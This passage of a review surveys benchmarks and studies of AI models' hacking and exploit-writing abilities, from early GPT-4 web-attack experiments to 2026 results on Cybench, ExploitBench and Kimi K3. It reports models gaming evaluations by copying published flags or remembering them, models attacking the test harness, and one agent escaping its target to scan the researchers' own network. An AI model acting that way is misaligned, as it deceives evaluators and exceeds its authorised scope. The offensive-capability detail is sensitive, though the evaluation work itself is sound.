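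This is decent evidence that GPT-4 could exploit some flaws without looking up a published exploit. It does not fully answer Rohlf, because the researchers had changed the agent's design and adapted its prompts to each vulnerability, for example to supply a user account. They again withheld the prompts and code.

Rohlf's criticism means the 87% can't be treated as a general success rate. Even if the 15 vulnerabilities had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 60% to 96%. CVE-Bench, a successor with more vulnerabilities, came later. The criticism weakens the comparison between models much less, because GPT-3.5 and the open-weight models failed every time even though they ran in the same agent framework and could have used the same public exploits.

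An attacker also doesn't need to be original. Happe and colleagues cite interviews in which professional penetration testers said they spend most of their time on known vulnerabilities and insecure settings. On simple targets, GPT-4 could probably find a published exploit, adapt it and run it without help, which is useful to an attacker. Rohlf's own description of GPT-4 as "an intelligent scanner and crawler" is close to this.

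### Where the weaker models went wrong

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in every one of these studies that tested both, and so it did in AutoAttacker, another 2024 study that Happe and colleagues review. AutoAttacker gave models 14 tasks to carry out after a break-in, apparently with fairly detailed descriptions. The table shows how many tasks each model completed:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Open-weight models |
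|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, 10 machines, with a person's help | 6 | 2 | – |
| Linux privilege escalation, 12 machines | 4 to 10 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 4 (Llama 3) |
| AutoAttacker, 14 tasks | 14 | 3 | 0 (Llama 2) |
| Test websites, 15 tasks, five tries | 11 | 1 | 0 (eight models) |
| Disclosed vulnerabilities, 15 tasks, five tries | 13 | 0 | 0 (eight models) |

Models often lost track of the attack. *PentestGPT* found that they could handle basic tasks and use testing tools but struggled to keep the relevant context in view. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024), summarizing the same work, reports that they had good intuition about what to do next but lost context as the exchange went on. This happened partly because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and web pages and system logs fill it quickly. Happe and colleagues' agent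 shortened its record of past commands to fit, so something it learned early might be gone by the time it was useful. That would explain why a running summary doubled GPT-4-Turbo's score.

Many of the open-weight models failed on the test websites before their knowledge of hacking could matter. Fang and colleagues found that these models often could not use tools such as the browser correctly. This was true even of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and of a 34-billion-parameter model trained on more than a million examples from GPT-4.

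OpenChat 3.5, with only 7 billion parameters, was the best of the open-weight models. It used the tools properly and attempted the right kind of attack 25.3% of the time. On one task of medium difficulty, it picked the right attack in 80% of its tries, while GPT-4 completed that task in 40%. But OpenChat failed to use what it learned from probing a site, and it never completed an attack. Both it and a Llama model ten times its size scored zero, though a score that gave credit for partial progress would have put OpenChat ahead.

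Models also repeated attacks that had already failed. Deng and colleagues had PentestGPT keep a tree of tasks partly to prevent this. When GPT-4 had no description of the vulnerability, it typically settled on one type of attack and tried variations of it without going back to consider another. Happe and colleagues found that models had difficulty with attacks of several steps that required waiting for something else to happen.

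### What a score of zero meant

The open-weight models that scored zero were close to useless at the tasks, not just unlucky. Each model had 75 tries in each Illinois study, five on each of 15 tasks. A model that succeeded in one try out of 20 on average would have had about a 98% chance of at least one success. The test itself may partly explain why they did so badly.

Some of the eight open-weight models probably had context windows too short for the task. In the study of disclosed vulnerabilities, an average GPT-4 run used 347,000 tokens of input over about 24 actions, or roughly 14,000 tokens per call if the agent called the model once per action. Three of the eight were versions of Llama 2, whose window of about 4,000 tokens could have held only a fraction of that input.

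The models also had unequal support for using tools. The researchers ran GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface for building agents, which managed tools and long conversations, but ran the open-weight models without it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well each model fitted the software around it. This can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-3.5 also used OpenAI's interface and completed only one of 30 tasks across the two studies.

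Refusals seem to have mattered less. Fang and colleagues found that OpenAI's service did not block the website attacks, and AutoAttacker was the only study in Happe and colleagues' review to mention a safety filter interfering. Refusals were more frequent in the later experiment with teams of agents, where Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) refused 31% of the time. When it did try, it did not exploit any vulnerabilities, and neither did Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), although both were larger and newer than the models in the first two studies. Zhu and colleagues report that both often repeated the same wrong approach.

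Fang and colleagues predicted in 2024 that open-weight models would become able to hack websites with further tuning. Two 2025 projects that trained open-weight models on hacking tasks offer a partial check. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), by researchers at Monash University and Amazon Web Services, reports gains of up to 11.4 percentage points on three collections of capture-the-flag tasks. Its best model, with 32 billion parameters, matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports gains of up to 9.9% on three such collections, and its 32-billion-parameter model came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

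A model less than half the size of the largest Llama 2 could therefore do much better than zero at hacking tasks, so size alone is unlikely to explain the zero scores of 2024. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the training on hacking. The gains were moderate, and *Cyber-Zero* started from recent models such as Qwen3, so better general training may account for much of the difference from Llama 2. Both projects also measured success on puzzles, whereas the Illinois group had used websites and real software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also not a very demanding comparison, since in 2024 it had recovered only 17.5% of the flags unaided on Cybench, one of the three collections that *Cyber-Zero* used.

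## Hacking puzzles with hidden flags

Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) became a standard test of AI hacking ability largely because they are easy to grade. A model is very unlikely to guess a flag, so a short program can grade thousands of attempts. In the Illinois experiments, the researchers had to judge by hand whether each attack had worked.

Researchers could also use existing puzzles, since hackers have competed at them since 1993, when the DEF CON conference held the first contest. Tests of language models mostly use the "Jeopardy" format, in which each puzzle stands alone. In the other format, teams attack each other's systems while defending their own. But organizers and players often publish solutions to old puzzles, and a flag proves only that the model got the answer, not how. In 2026, researchers read the records of successful runs and found that many did not contain the intended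 attack, and some contained no attack at all.

### One puzzle from start to finish

Zhang and colleagues describe in detail a Cybench task called MOTP, from a Hong Kong competition. The target is a small website with a login page protected by one-time passwords.

The agent gets a one-line goal, to capture the flag on a named server, and a copy of the website's source code. The copy contains a dummy flag in place of the real one, which is only on the server, so the agent can't find it just by reading the files. The agent works in an isolated environment running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools.

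At each turn, the model writes some reasoning, an update on its plan and one command. The agent's memory holds only the original instructions and the last three turns. If the agent reads the code carefully, it will notice that the programmers left working login details in the files and that the check on one-time passwords is flawed. It then has to send the server a login request that exploits both mistakes, and the server returns the flag. The agent submits the flag and scores 1. The grader also gives a 1 if the real flag appears in a command's output, even if the model never submits it.

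### Four collections of puzzles

The first widely used collection, InterCode-CTF (2023), has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. According to a review in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 solved 40 of the tasks but struggled with those that needed several steps of investigation.

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) uses harder puzzles from New York University's annual student competition. The researchers started with 568 and kept 200, checking by hand that each one still worked, because old puzzles can break when the software they depend on changes. The model receives only the description and files that human competitors received. More than half of the tasks are about cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Only 19 are about websites, so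 a score on this collection is a poor guide to how a model would do at the web attacks in the Illinois experiments.

Cybench, also from 2024, has only 40 tasks, but they come from professional-level competitions and are more recent. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every task to prove it could be solved. They rated difficulty by how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. These times ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

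The fourth collection, *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), has 15 original tasks, each based on a technique in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers use. One task, for example, is about lateral movement. Because the tasks were new, no model could have seen the solutions in training when the benchmark first came out. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do some reconnaissance and exploitation, while smaller open-weight models showed little ability.

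| Collection | Year | Tasks | Where the tasks came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 2023 | 100 | a high-school competition |
| NYU CTF Bench | 2024 | 200 | a university competition |
| Cybench | 2024 | 40 | four professional-level competitions |
| 3CB | 2024 | 15 | written for the test |

### Partial credit

If a score counts only flags, an agent that fails at the last step scores zero, the same as one that cannot open a file. This matters most with weak models, such as the open-weight models that all scored zero in the Illinois experiments.

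Cybench's intermediate questions are meant to deal with this. For the MOTP task, the agent has to name the file with the login details, the file with the password flaw, the faulty piece of code and the type of input that gets past it, and then recover the flag. In one run, GPT-4o scored 1 for the flag and 4/5 for the questions, the last of which is the flag itself. Its one mistake was naming the wrong file for the password flaw, though it then identified the faulty code in the right file.

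The questions also reveal part of the solution. For example, a question about which file contains the password flaw reveals that there is one. The score with questions therefore measures how well a model carries out an attack that someone else has planned, so it is more relevant to a person working with a model than to a model working alone.

Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, tested ten models on ten virtual machines from a practice site. They divided each published solution into checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold on the machine, and gave credit for each one an agent completed. The agents never saw the checkpoints, so the scoring gave them no hints. In preliminary tests, no agent gained full control of any machine, so counting only final flags would have given every model a score of zero. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed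 35% of the checkpoints on average, Qwen3-Next (80 billion parameters) completed 12%, and Nemotron-3 Nano (30 billion) completed 5%.

These results are not a good guide to the best models of 2026, because the researchers excluded expensive models and stopped every run after 60 steps. The step limit may not have mattered much, though, because the agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some repeated failing commands or started over several times. Others got into the machine and looked for the flag without first trying to gain administrator access.

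When people first tried to grade by hand which checkpoints an agent had reached, a single run often took hours. Al-Kaswan and colleagues instead had one language model summarize each run and another grade the summary. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two human graders had an average kappa of 0.78, and the best pair of models reached 0.72 against the humans. With one of the summarizing models, kappa was below zero whichever model did the grading, presumably because the summaries left out or distorted the evidence. Because 0.72 is the best result from twelve combinations, it may slightly overstate the agreement.

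The checkpoints also follow one published solution, so an agent that found a different way in could miss several of them. The researchers didn't see this happen in the runs they graded by hand, but it does happen on other tests.

### From 17.5% to 94% on Cybench

In 2024, the best unaided model scored 17.5% on Cybench, and no unaided model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

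Some later models did little better. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested Meta's Code World Model and three comparable models, including gpt-oss-120b, the larger relative of GPT-OSS-20b. Each model had ten attempts per task and solved between 17% and 27% of the tasks. Stronger models were already doing far better, although the report treats these results as a sign of the limits of "frontier LLMs". Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on Cybench with one attempt per task than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 did with several.

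By July 2026, the test had almost no room left to show improvement in the best models. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran 39 of the tasks three times per model in *Beyond Success Rate*, and GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%. It refused seven of the 117 attempts, which is enough to account for all its failures. The researchers allowed three guesses at each flag, which makes their test a little easier than the 2024 one, but this could hardly explain the rise from 17.5% to 94.1%.

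AISI has its own suite of 96 tasks, many of them in the same style, with four levels of difficulty. The lowest is for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the highest is for experts with ten or more years of experience. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. However, AISI uses 70 of the 96 tasks to compare models over time, and only eight of those are expert-level.

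A month after that result, the suite was reaching its limit as well. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

When scores on a test are this close to the maximum, the test is saturated and can no longer show which of two strong models is better or how fast they are improving. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." David Slater of Armadin told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "useless". Armadin had trained those agents further with the help of human experts, so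 their results don't show what an ordinary model can do. Saturated tests are still useful for small models, most of which score far below the maximum.

### How the models got their flags

Milner and colleagues checked whether models had obtained their flags legitimately. They ran six strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 240 puzzles from the Cybench, InterCode-CTF, Hack The Box and CTFTiny collections. The models recovered 1,056 flags.

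For each one, the researchers reconstructed the sequence of commands and outputs and looked for two moments, the first real attack on the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the attack came first and the flag then came from the target, they counted the solve as genuine. Two language models from different companies did most of the labeling. People then examined all 127 flags that had first appeared in a model's own reasoning. The results were as follows:

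| How the model got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By carrying out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| By working it out in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| By finding it exposed, with no attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| By remembering it or looking it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The 115 flags in the second row are mostly not a concern. In some puzzles, a solver can read the code and calculate the answer without running anything, and human reviewers confirmed the reasoning in these cases. The remaining 16.2% are more troubling because the record contains no evidence that the model had the skill the puzzle was supposed to test. This share was 31.0% on Cybench.

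Two of the runs show how this can happen, and a normal grader would give both full marks. On an InterCode-CTF task, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the file it needed, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway. On a Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server, so it searched the web, found the competition organizers' own solution and copied the flag from it.

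Counting only executed attacks lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed their ranking. Whether a solve is genuine also depends on which model produced it. Of the 196 puzzles that at least one model solved, 40.3% had both genuine and non-genuine solves, so deleting every puzzle with a non-genuine solve would also discard genuine ones.

Security researchers judged a sample of 92 solves without seeing the original labels. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" labels but only 86.7% of the "unsupported" ones, given when the flag seemed to have appeared without an attack. On a very easy puzzle, it can be hard to say whether reading a file counts as an attack. A detector that looked only at the command that first revealed the flag marked 28.2% of genuine solves and 29.0% of unsupported ones as suspicious, so it could not replace reading the whole record.

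A second audit found even more unintended solutions. In *Watching Agents Work* (2026), Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, tested open-weight and Anthropic models on 54 deliberately vulnerable websites without giving them source code or hints. Half of all solves departed from the intended path, and Koyalwar reports that 27% of them used a genuinely different exploit. On six websites, models got the flag without exploiting anything, in one case by making an ordinary purchase.

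It is debatable how much an unintended route should count against a model, since real attackers don't care which flaw the designer had in mind. In one of Koyalwar's runs, the model had a database attack working by its sixth turn, then found and used an exposed password at its eleventh. A human penetration tester might do the same. The run is decent evidence that the model can get into a badly protected website, though it reveals little about the model's skill at database attacks. Taking the flag from the testing software, as happened in several runs, is different because that software would not exist in a real attack.

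### Leaked solutions and broken puzzles

Only 17 of Milner and colleagues' 1,056 flags came from memory or from looking up the answer. This count may understate contamination because it includes only cases in which the model produced the flag without an attack. If a model remembers how a puzzle works and then carries out the solution on the server, the solve would presumably look genuine.

One way to test for contamination is to compare old puzzles with new ones. *CTFusion* (2026), by Lee, Bae and Yun, used live competitions, whose puzzles no model could have seen. According to Milner and colleagues' summary, agents solved 14.4% of the tasks in NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% of the live ones. The live puzzles may have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole gap. The effect of web search is clearer, since giving an agent a search tool raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and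 several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions.

Researchers can also rewrite an old puzzle so that it looks different but works the same way. *Capture the Flags* (2026) did this with changes such as renaming parts of the source code and making it harder to read. After one set of combined changes, models made nearly twice as many tool calls, mostly to search the code for the important parts. This suggests that they were working from the code they were given, though they may still have remembered the general idea of the solution.

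Koyalwar doubts that memory explains the high scores on the 54 websites. The test generates a new flag each time it starts, and the models saw only the running site. Out of 54 failed runs, Koyalwar also found 46 in which the model attacked the right flaw but could not finish, and only one in which it never discovered the flaw. That pattern fits a model with plenty of general knowledge about vulnerabilities, which it could have learned from published solutions to other puzzles.

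Broken puzzles, by contrast, lower scores. Koyalwar started with 60 websites and discarded six that did not work. Had they stayed in the test, even a perfect model could not have honestly scored above 90%. In the two runs that Milner and colleagues describe, the models could not reach the file or server they needed, so an honest attempt would have failed regardless of skill.

Models can also behave differently when a task is impossible. Koyalwar found that models targeted the testing software most often when a puzzle had no solution. The software looked like any other service on the network from inside the test environment, and nobody had told the models that it was off limits. In a more alarming case, reported by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, the target machine shut down during a run, but the agent kept working on the researchers' own computer, scanned the local network and began probing other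 systems. The researchers stopped it and fixed the fault.

### How scaffolds and budgets change the score

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four scaffolds. With a more flexible terminal or web search, Claude did better than in the standard scaffold and GPT-4o did worse. So there may be no single best scaffold for comparing models, and using the same one for all of them can still favor some.

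A system's design can greatly affect how many puzzles it solves. EnIGMA, which gives a model interactive tools such as a debugger, solved 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench. D-CIPHER, which divides the work among three agents, solved 19.0%. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) credits the gain to this division of labor. Specialized designs may be losing their advantage, though. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues built several hacking agents of increasing complexity and compared them with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 30 web puzzles. Claude Code solved 19, about as many as the specialized agents, and had trouble with the same kinds of puzzle.

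The setup can still make a large difference. Five of the six models that Milner and colleagues tested on Cybench also appear in the study by Kassianik and colleagues, where their median score was 73.5%. In Milner and colleagues' tests, which used D-CIPHER, the median model recovered the flag in only 36% of runs, even before the researchers checked how it had done so. Milner and colleagues allowed more money per attempt ($3, compared with $2.10 or less), so budget doesn't explain the gap. D-CIPHER may suit recent models badly, or more of the target servers may have been unreachable.

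Kassianik and colleagues also studied the effect of cost. They capped spending on each attempt, then went back through the records to see how many tasks a model would have solved with a lower cap. These are some of their results on Cybench:

| Model | Cap per attempt | Success rate | Refusals (of 117) | Cost per solved task | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $1.16 | 21 |
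| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $1.45 | 145 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $1.03 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $3.18 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $0.42 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0.0% | 117 | – | 0 |

The cheap open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash got most of the way to GPT-5.5's score by trying many more things. Opus 4.8 gained even more from the extra money. In one run, it solved 74.4% of the tasks with the full budget but would have solved 55.6% with a cap of $0.80. GPT-5.5 gained less than three points, because it had usually finished before reaching $0.80. A cap in dollars therefore favors cheap models, which can do more work before they reach it.

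The last two rows measure refusals. Fable 5 refused on every attempt before running any commands. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, though other things may also have changed between the two sets of runs.

The lightest models in the study did much worse than DeepSeek v4 Flash. Step 3.7 Flash solved 40.2%, Qwen 3.5 Flash 35.9%, GPT-5.4 Mini 29.1% (with a lower cap) and GLM 4.7 Flash 25.6%. Even GLM 4.7 Flash scored higher than the best unaided result in 2024, 17.5%, although the test conditions were different.

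AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar pattern on AISI's own tasks. The open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind the frontier. Open-weight models were also cheaper; for example, on tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures matter more than the record Cybench score to anyone worried about attackers running a model privately.

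### Puzzles and defended systems

A model that gets a flag by attacking the server has shown that it can exploit the kind of flaw in that puzzle. But the puzzle's designer made this much easier by including a flaw that leads to the flag and, usually, little other code to search. On a real system, the attacker doesn't know whether there is a way in at all, and may spend days on a part of the software that turns out to be secure.

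Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that CTFs also do not test whether an attacker can stay hidden, keep access to a machine, move through a network or deal with defenders. AISI similarly notes that its expert-level tasks test particular skills in isolation.

In late 2025, *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven leading models on single vulnerabilities, chains of vulnerabilities and targets with defenses. The models struggled with the more complex scenarios, and none got past the defenses. The company Irregular's *FrontierCyber* test goes further by using real systems with their normal protections and no planted flaws, and by not telling the model where to look.

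Some models can now attack better-protected networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls, where AISI had not deliberately left a way in. Both Astra models broke through it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved 87.2% of Cybench in July, failed on every attempt. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so refusals probably don't explain Sol's failures.

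## Building exploits for real software

Flaws in real software are programmers' mistakes, unlike those in CTF puzzles, and many give an attacker nothing useful. To measure how well a model can attack real software, researchers therefore have to record how far it gets after triggering a flaw.

### From a crash to control

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, group the 16 steps of their test into five levels, following the way human exploit developers work. They wrote the steps for V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, but other tests fit on the same ladder:

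| Level | What the attacker can do | Tests that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Make the program run the flawed lines of code | – |
| Triggering | Make the flaw cause a crash or another visible error | CyberGym |
| Limited control | Read or change memory inside a walled-off part of the program | – |
| Wide control | Read or change memory elsewhere in the program | – |
| Code execution | Make the program run the attacker's own instructions | ExploitGym, Anthropic's Firefox test |

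ExploitBench gives credit at every level.

A crash is weak evidence that a model can write an exploit. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs, have caused crashes automatically for years. To turn a crash into control of the program, an attacker also has to understand how the program arranges its memory and get past its defenses, and sometimes there may be no practical way to do that. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. The flaw crashes FFmpeg, but they think it would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview also found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but in several thousand scans it never turned one into a working remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of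 defense.

A crash can do damage without any exploit. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The attacker could take down a company's network this way, but couldn't steal anything from it.

People can also underrate a flaw. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have dismissed one in the FreeBSD operating system after reading the code, because a standard defense should have blocked any exploit. Mythos Preview's attempt to write an exploit showed that the defense did not cover that part of the code. Tests that look only for crashes would also miss some serious flaws. For example, mistakes in the V8 component that translates web-page code into machine instructions often produce wrong instructions instead of a memory error.

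### CyberGym and CVE-Bench

CyberGym (2025), which uses flaws from 188 open-source projects, is the largest of the tests that only require a model to crash the software. According to Lee and Brumley, the best result in the original paper was about 20%, compared with the 83.8% that Mythos 5 reached in 2026. CyberGym does not measure how many of those crashes Mythos 5 could have turned into exploits.

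CVE-Bench (2025) uses serious vulnerabilities in web applications, which fit the ladder less well. Lee and Brumley describe a web attack as essentially a single step, in which the attacker either gets the result, such as a copy of the database, or does not. A success on CVE-Bench is therefore a complete attack on one application. This is more than a CyberGym crash, but it may have taken far less work than a browser exploit.

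When CVE-Bench came out, the best agents exploited up to 13% of its vulnerabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped using it because its models' scores were too close to the maximum. Some of that rise may come from contamination, since the vulnerabilities are public.

### Forty-one flaws in Chrome's engine

For each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, the model gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but not an input that triggers the flaw. An attacker who reads a new patch and targets people who have not installed it yet is in much the same position. Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts per flaw and counted everything it achieved in any of them.

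The grader runs each submission three times, changing the secret values and memory layout each time, and the submission must work in every run. A submission that relies on a fixed memory address copied from a published exploit therefore fails. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none earned credit. They also saw models use general techniques, presumably learned in training, as a human expert would.

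The test runs V8 with its own sandbox on, but without the rest of the browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) compares the top level to taking control of one browser tab. To take over the whole computer, an attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox.

This table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each level, without help during the run:

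| Model | Triggering | Limited control | Wide control | Code execution | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
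| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

On a test that counted only crashes, GPT-5.5 would have scored about three-quarters as high as Mythos Preview. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Anthropic models, triggered few of the flaws and got no further with any of them. Small models do better at the much easier task of recognizing a flaw in a short piece of code that someone has picked out for them.

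The weaker models' results depended heavily on the type of flaw. They did best on flaws in V8's code for handling WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs. That code is fairly self-contained. Mythos Preview's 18 successes covered several types of flaw.

### How far Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5

Mythos Preview leads the table by 18 flaws to 0 in code execution, and it is far ahead by other counts too. GPT-5.5 reached code execution on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. They also ran every model with coaching, meaning that the scaffold prompted it to keep going if it stopped early and to finish up when its turns were running out. Cheng and colleagues count 21 flaws for Mythos Preview by combining the runs with and without coaching. They add that only one other model on the public leaderboard had reached code execution, on two flaws, with its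 developer's own scaffold.

Lee and Brumley doubt that the other models just needed more turns, because the failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. This is not conclusive, since a model can also stop too early. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws, up from 13, but it still did not reach code execution, so stopping too early explains only part of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8 with coaching, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

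Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the full records to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. In one run, Mythos Preview carried out an approach that is hard to explain as memorization, because no public description of it existed. Public exploits for the flaw worked only some of the time. Lee and the author of one of them had once discussed this more reliable approach but dismissed it as too complex.

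Epoch AI notes that early comparisons of Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview relied heavily on nearly saturated tests, which hid the difference in their ability to write exploits. ExploitGym, a test with 898 flaws, was far from saturated. With two hours per flaw and the main defenses switched off, Mythos Preview reached code execution through the intended flaw on 157, about 17%, and Opus 4.6 did so on 15. Including runs that used some other flaw, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and Opus 4.6 captured 36.

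Mythos Preview's 18 successful exploits on ExploitBench cost about $1,400 each, including the cost of failed attempts. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who exploits one of these flaws in the version of V8 then in use. Earning that reward is harder, because ExploitBench does not test whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure which version the victim has, or whether security software would notice it.

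### Anthropic's own tests on Firefox and open-source projects

Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment in which Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits. They gave Mythos Preview the same flaws, all in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. It produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control of the processor's working memory in another 29 attempts.

These are counts of successful attempts on a shared set of flaws, so they do not mean that the model found 181 different ways to break into Firefox. The target was again a test program without the browser's sandbox. The experiment is still good evidence of a change between the two models, because both were tested on the same flaws with the same defenses missing.

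In another test, Anthropic does not tell the model about any flaw. It runs each model once on about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash on a five-tier scale. A basic crash is tier 1, and complete control over what the program does next is tier 5. (Lee and Brumley number their levels the other way round, with 1 at the top.)

Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 in only one. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the lowest two tiers and a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and reached tier 5 on ten targets, all fully patched. Ten is a tiny share of the 7,000 entry points, but nobody knows how many of them lead to an exploitable flaw. The change from none to ten probably matters more to a defender than the percentage, since an attacker can run the model on thousands of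 programs and use any exploits that work.

Carlini and colleagues also make the much broader claim that Mythos Preview can find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, but the details they give support a slightly narrower one. On FreeBSD, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and gained full control of a server over the network, with no human help after the first request. On Linux, its exploits all required an existing account on the machine. Later in the post, they write that it built exploits for "most other major operating systems".

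On its own, Mythos Preview found flaws in browsers and wrote the first exploits for them. The researchers then worked with it to make some of those exploits more powerful. One result was a web page that could take over a visitor's whole computer.

Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports and exploits. Once it releases the files, anyone can use the fingerprints to confirm that the files existed in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the fingerprints prove nothing about what the files contain.

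The model's results on older Linux flaws are easier to interpret. The researchers gave it a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It then tried to write exploits for those 40, and more than half of its attempts succeeded. For a few flaws, it referred to published explanations of how to exploit them, so memory helped with some of the exploits.

### Kimi K3, an open-weight model

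Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and most attackers have to use models that are available to anyone. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, one of the strongest of these models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released it on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 did not reach code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. By this measure, it was no better than the public models that Lee and Brumley had tested in May, and at least three months behind Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results on *FrontierCyber*, which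 uses real systems. The model made some progress but completed no challenge that Irregular could verify.

AISI and CAISI call their assessment of Kimi K3 preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability only on ExploitBench.

The closed American models ran with their safeguards switched off for the comparison. Kimi K3 didn't need this change, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. The gap between the American models and Kimi K3 is therefore smaller for an ordinary attacker than the scores suggest, since the public versions of the American models would refuse or block much of this work.

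### OpenAI's Critical level and the evidence for Astra

To reach OpenAI's Critical level, a model must either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or produce a new kind of attack on hardened targets.

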